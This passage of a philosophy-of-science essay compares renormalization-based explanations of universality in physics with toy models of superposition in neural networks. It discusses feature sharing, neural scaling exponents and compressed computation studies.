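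The last objection is to the demand for answers to all three questions. If symmetry explains how a fluid flows, Lange sees no reason why the explanation should be incomplete until someone explains the symmetry. McKenna replies that without the answers, the match between the lattice gas and real fluids might be a helpful coincidence, and nobody would know how far to trust it. That is a good reason to want the answers, but it concerns how we know that an explanation is right. A doctor may need a blood test to learn that a virus caused a fever, but the virus explains the fever. Lange has the stronger argument when the question is why one fluid flows as it does.

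### Why apples and bowling balls roll

Povich goes further, arguing that renormalization cannot answer the three questions by itself. It shows that certain details are irrelevant but not why they are. Similarly, knowing that the cerebellum appears to be irrelevant to consciousness, even though it has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, does not explain why. Renormalization also cannot explain why water has the symmetry it needs and some liquid crystals do not. The explanation lies in the molecules, which in liquid crystals are often shaped like rods, giving the liquid a preferred direction.

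The coin and die examples suggest that Povich is right about the shared features but less clearly right about the irrelevant details. Each round halves the excess kurtosis, and anyone who follows the calculation can see why it does, and therefore why the number of faces stops mattering. But the calculation does not explain why coins and dice have finite variance. That follows from a fact about the coins and dice themselves, which is that their scores cannot exceed a fixed maximum.

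Povich then argues that a common features account needs no answers to the three questions. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are all roughly spherical. Their colour makes no difference, but we don't need the physics of colour to explain why they roll. We also don't need to know why such different things are all spherical, and there may be no interesting answer. Like Lange, Povich adds that if it were a mistake to cite anything that itself needs explaining, nearly every explanation would be mistaken.

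On Povich's own account, a model explains if it accurately represents what the phenomenon depends on, whether or not the dependence is causal. Someone who has such a model can say what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose biologists gave every male in a population, over many generations, an injection that increased its metabolism, so that sons took more resources to raise. Fisher's model implies that the population would move away from equal numbers of males and females. On this view, renormalization is still an important way to discover which features matter, but it is not a separate kind of explanation.

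### One system or many?

Later papers question what renormalization explains. Franklin (2018) argues that field-theoretic renormalization, which treats a material as a continuous field, explains universality, but that real-space renormalization does not explain it adequately. Kadanoff's blocks belong to the real-space version, so if Franklin is right, Batterman and Rice chose the weaker version as their illustration.

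Sullivan (2019) argues in *Universality caused* that these explanations are causal, contrary to the common view. The mathematics starts from a description of how the parts of a material interact, and each round of averaging describes the same interactions more coarsely. Explanations that cover several systems can also be causal. For example, biologists explain the similar fur and claws of golden moles and marsupial moles, which are not closely related, by the similar habitats in which they evolved.

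In *Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, Rice (2022) defends the universality approach with a model of flocking. In the Vicsek model, each particle repeatedly takes the average direction of its neighbours, with some random error. When the particles are dense and the error is small, they all end up heading the same way. Researchers have applied the model to bacteria, insects, fish and birds, which power their movements and sense their neighbours in very different ways. Rice argues that describing those causes more abstractly need not uncover a cause that all the groups share. Rice adds that even features common to every flock may not be enough to produce flocking without the particular causes at work in each.

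This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that a pattern must have the same causes wherever it appears. It is less serious for Povich, who doesn't require the shared features to be causes. Rice allows that scientists use minimal models to find features that very different systems share and that make a difference to the pattern.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from people asking different questions. Rodriguez separates two such questions about fluids near their critical temperature. The first is why xenon has an exponent of about 0.33. One can answer that xenon is three-dimensional, that one number describes its ordering, and that all such systems have that exponent. The second is why all such systems share the exponent, which the first answer takes for granted. Answering it requires showing that their other differences disappear at large scales, which physicists do by renormalization.

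Lange and Povich have a good case on the question about xenon alone, because the features it shares with the model are enough to answer it. Batterman and Rice have the stronger case on the question about the whole class, because a list of shared features does not show that nothing else matters. But the systems in the class must still share the right features, as the square-grid gas shows. The Ising model can leave out everything about xenon's atoms and still give the right exponent, but a two-dimensional version would give the wrong one.

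## What do toy models of superposition show about real neural networks?

Physicists can explain why the Ising model gets xenon's exponent right, but researchers who study artificial neural networks are still working out how far their toy models apply. A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a piece of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. A training program adjusts the network's weights, which can number in the billions, until its errors are small. Because nobody writes the rules the network follows, researchers then have to work out how it does its job.

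Neural networks would be easier to understand if each neuron responded to one recognizable thing, such as a dog's snout. Some neurons in image networks do, but many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Neurons that respond to only one thing seem to be rare in large language models, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). The team, from Harvard and the AI company Anthropic, built a very small network to test one explanation for polysemantic neurons.

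A layer of five neurons produces five numbers, which define a point in a five-dimensional space. Suppose the network represents each feature, or property of the input, as a direction in that space. Five directions can all be at right angles, so that a reading along one is unaffected by the others, but a sixth has to overlap some of them. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This causes interference, in which one active feature makes others look slightly active. Single neurons also respond to several features, because there are more features than neurons.

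### Twenty features in five dimensions

Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, so Elhage and colleagues invented some. Their model works as follows.

1. Make an input *x*, a list of *n* numbers with one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability *S* (the sparsity) and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1.
2. Compress the list into *m* numbers, fewer than *n*, by computing *h* = *Wx*. Each column of the matrix *W* is one feature's direction.
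3. Try to recover the input by computing *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*), where *b* is a list of adjustable offsets and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.
4. Adjust *W* and *b* to reduce the loss, which is the sum of *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)² over all features and inputs. The weighting *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*.

One run had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 70% as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the trained network gave each of the five most important features its own dimension and did not represent the other fifteen. A version without the ReLU did this at every level of sparsity. As features became sparser, the network with the ReLU represented more of them. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At higher sparsity, the most important features also shared dimensions,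 and the arrangements became more complicated.

A toy network with five features and two dimensions represents more of the features as they become sparser. When the features are dense, it represents two, at right angles. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, it represents four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

### Why sharing a dimension can pay

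The smallest case is two equally important features in one dimension. Each is active with probability *p* and, when active, takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network can store them in opposite directions, as the single number *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. With no offsets, the two outputs are ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*).

If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If the values are 0.8 and 0.3, then *h* is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0. Each is wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 has an average square of 1/6, and there are two outputs, so the average error when both features are active is 1/3. That happens with probability *p*², which makes the cost of sharing

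*p*²/3.

Alternatively, the network can store one feature perfectly and always guess the other's average, *p*/2. The cost is then the variance of the second feature,

*p*/3 − *p*²/4.

Sharing is cheaper when *p* is below 4/7.

| Chance that a feature is active | Error if the features share | Error if one is dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.0160 |
| 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.057 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
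| 0.8 | 0.213 | 0.107 |

At *p* = 0.05, sharing has about one-nineteenth the error of dropping the second feature. Dropping it would be better than sharing only if it were less than about a thirty-seventh as important as the first. When Elhage and colleagues trained two-feature networks over a range of sparsities and importances, the arrangement the networks learned changed abruptly, as their own similar calculation had implied.

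The ReLU is essential. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze a version where features are only on or off. They show that without a ReLU, even the best linear readout misses half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. Their threshold for sharing is 1/2, partly because they record a dropped feature as zero instead of guessing its average. Such details change the threshold, but in both versions, as *p* falls, the error from sharing shrinks with the square of *p*, while the error from dropping a feature shrinks only in proportion to *p*.

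### What the authors expected to carry over

Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their results. They expected superposition and the mixture of single-feature and polysemantic neurons to carry over, but were much less sure about the geometry. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and other regular shapes. They said this seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be partly peculiar to their model.

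Later work supports that caution. Shi and colleagues describe a similar toy model with a different objective, in which features tend to form one large overlapping block instead of many small shapes. Correlations between features can produce clusters and rings.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Suppose two features lie at right angles, one along each of two neurons. Rotating both directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles and no information is lost. Even when a network has enough neurons to give every feature its own, its random starting weights can assign several features to the same neuron, and training can leave them there. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network. Schelling warned that different motives can produce the same pattern of segregation,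 and a polysemantic neuron is similarly weak evidence of what produced it.

### A prediction about language models

A better test is to derive a number from the toy model and look for it in large networks. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) did this for language models in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Their loss, which measures how badly they predict, falls in a regular way as the models grow. Liu and colleagues proposed that superposition is an important reason for this pattern.

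The argument is geometrical. If a direction has length 1 in a space of *m* dimensions, the squares of its overlaps with *m* perpendicular axes add up to 1, by Pythagoras's theorem, so the average squared overlap is 1/*m*. Two directions chosen at random also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*. If the loss comes mainly from squared overlaps, doubling the network's width, *m*, should halve the loss.

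They first tested this in a version of the 2022 model with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, adjusting the training rule to strengthen or weaken superposition. When superposition was weak, the loss came from dropped features, so it depended on how common those features were. When superposition was strong, the loss fell roughly as 1/*m* for three very different patterns of feature frequency, with fitted exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. But if frequencies fall off more steeply than about the 1.5 power of a feature's rank, the loss falls faster than 1/*m*. Token frequencies in ordinary text fall off with an exponent of about 1, so the 1/*m* rule should hold for them.

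Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the language-model head, the final layer that turns the network's internal state into a prediction. Squared overlaps between these directions fell roughly as 1/*m*, where *m* is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as a power of width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width cut it to about 53%, compared with 50% for an exponent of 1. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, implied an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

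This is a real success for such a small model, since the prediction could have failed badly. But random directions would also have squared overlaps of 1/*m*, so finding these overlaps in the head is weak evidence of what training did. The loss is a more demanding test, though the fit allowed a separate constant for each model family and text to account for the loss that no increase in size would remove.

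Shi and colleagues note other limits to the comparison. It treats tokens as the basic features, although a language model presumably represents many things besides single tokens. It examines only the head, not the intermediate layers. The derivation also assumes that the learned directions are spread evenly through the space, which simulations support for the toy model but nobody has proved for a language model. They conclude that the fit supports an interpretation of the head but does not identify what drives the loss across the whole network.

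Larger models in these families are usually deeper as well as wider, which also makes the exponent harder to interpret. In a later position paper, *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) attribute part of the loss to limited depth. They argue that this part falls as one over the number of layers, because layers doing similar work average out one another's errors. If width and depth grow in proportion, the width and depth parts of the loss both fall as 1/*m*, so an exponent near 1 cannot show how much of the loss is due to superposition. Liu and Gore acknowledge this for the Farseer models, whose width and depth grow in exact proportion. The Chinchilla models vary more in shape, so Liu and Gore could fit the two parts separately. They fixed the exponents in advance at the values their theory predicts.

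### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

Neural networks have to compute with features as well as store them. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. If features don't share neurons, each absolute value takes two neurons, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse, the network shared neurons between them and handled more features than it had neurons. Researchers call this computation in superposition.

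Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, built what looked like another example while testing a method for breaking networks into parts. Their network had 50 neurons and 100 inputs. At any time, most inputs were zero and the rest were between −1 and 1. For each input *x*, the network had to output *x* + ReLU(*x*). A direct connection carried *x* past the neurons, so they only had to compute ReLU(*x*).

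One neuron can compute one ReLU, so the obvious way to handle 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons is to compute 50 of them perfectly and ignore the other 50. An active input is positive half the time, and the average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so ignoring an input gives an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active. The other half of the inputs have no error, so this averages 1/12, or 0.0833, over all 100. The trained network had a lower error, so it seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" because they suspected it might differ from computation in superposition, but they could not settle the question.

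Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. Before reaching the neurons, the 100 inputs passed into a space of 1,000 dimensions, each along its own random direction. Random directions in that many dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√1000, or 3%. The direct connection therefore delivered each input with a little of every other active input mixed in, and the neurons could lower the loss by correcting the mixture. In effect, their task was to produce

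ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*,

where the matrix *M* describes the unwanted mixing.

When Bhagat and colleagues set *M* to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline loss of 0.0833 on sparse inputs. A network already trained with the mixing lost its advantage as soon as they continued training without it, so the mixing did more than help the network find a good solution. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing up to a point, and the neurons mostly worked along the 50 directions in which *M* was strongest. The baseline was also a poor comparison, because the obvious solution has a loss of 0.0833 only when there is no mixing. Part of the mechanism is still unexplained, since a network they built by hand from *M* beat the baseline but did not match the trained one.

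In a follow-up study, *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the direct connection, which also removed the mixing, and changed the loss. Training on squared error still produced the obvious solution of ignoring half the inputs. Training on the fourth power of the error produced a network that handled all 100 functions about equally well. An error of 2 counts as much as four errors of 1 under squared error but as much as sixteen under the fourth power, so ignoring half the inputs raises the loss much more. Every exponent above 2 that they tried, starting at 2.5, had the same effect.

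This time the authors also worked out how the network did it. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve sets. The output layer identifies the input by which set is active. When the authors moved one input's pattern of activity onto another input's neurons, the strongest output was the one for the second input in every pair they tested. Given the sets, a description with three adjustable numbers came within 13% of the trained network's loss. The obvious solution's loss was 28 times the trained network's.

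Much of this was researchers correcting their own work, since Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers. The final result is well supported for the network they studied, but language models have many layers and are trained with a different loss, cross-entropy. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether anything similar happens in language models. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites other work by the same two authors as evidence that large language models correct errors in individual features. Computing in superposition over many layers may require such correction.

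### What kind of explanation is this?

The 2022 model appears to be autonomous by the definition of Reutlinger and colleagues, who wrote before any of these models existed. Its equations are exact, but researchers have no well-confirmed general theory with which to predict which features a large network will represent, or to correct the toy model for the layers it leaves out. This is a reason to read the model as a how-possibly explanation of polysemantic neurons in language models. Superposition could produce these neurons, but so could chance or a rotation, and identifying the cause in a particular network requires evidence from that network.

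Schelling's checkerboard only represents a city, whereas the 2022 model is itself a small neural network, with weights that came from training. When it stores five features in two dimensions, it is an actual case of superposition. Elhage and colleagues make the same point when they say that neural networks have such properties in at least some regimes. Fumagalli's objection, that a model with no known link to the world cannot show what is possible there, therefore has little force here. The model is a counterexample to the belief that a layer can represent only as many features as it has dimensions, much as the Kac ring is a counterexample to a claim about reversible laws.

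The toy model proves things only about networks whose features someone has supplied. The experimenters made the features sparse and gave each its own place in the input, so the model cannot show that a language model's features have these properties. Some evidence suggests that not all of them do. Shi and colleagues cite studies of language models in which certain quantities vary along curves and certain concepts take up several dimensions.

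The compressed computation model is harder to understand than Schelling's. Anyone can follow the moves on the checkerboard, because Schelling wrote the rules. But training determined how the 50 neurons worked, and researchers who knew every weight and had measured the loss still could not tell what the network was computing. Reutlinger and colleagues hold that a model gives understanding only to someone who grasps it. If so, a small trained network gives little understanding until someone has explained the network itself, even if its loss is low.

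Batterman and Rice's account suggests a more ambitious defence, that toy networks and language models belong to one universality class. Liu and Gore explicitly make a claim of this kind, proposing that in current language models the exponents for width, depth and training time are fixed, while the details of data and design change only the coefficients. They say the hypothesis needs more verification and present a rival view, that the exponents come from the statistics of the data.

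Establishing such a claim would require showing that depth, data and task make no difference to the behaviour. For some behaviours, the evidence already suggests otherwise. The geometrical shapes change with the training objective, and the 50-neuron network shares its neurons under one loss but not another. The 1/*m* rule is a better candidate because it survived large changes in feature frequencies, but it fails when superposition is weak or frequencies fall off too steeply. Agreement between fitted exponents also does not explain why other details make no difference, whereas renormalization did explain this for fluids and magnets. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter a network's width or the statistics of its features. One way to begin would be to train models of different widths with the same number of layers, so that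 added depth could not explain any fall in the loss.
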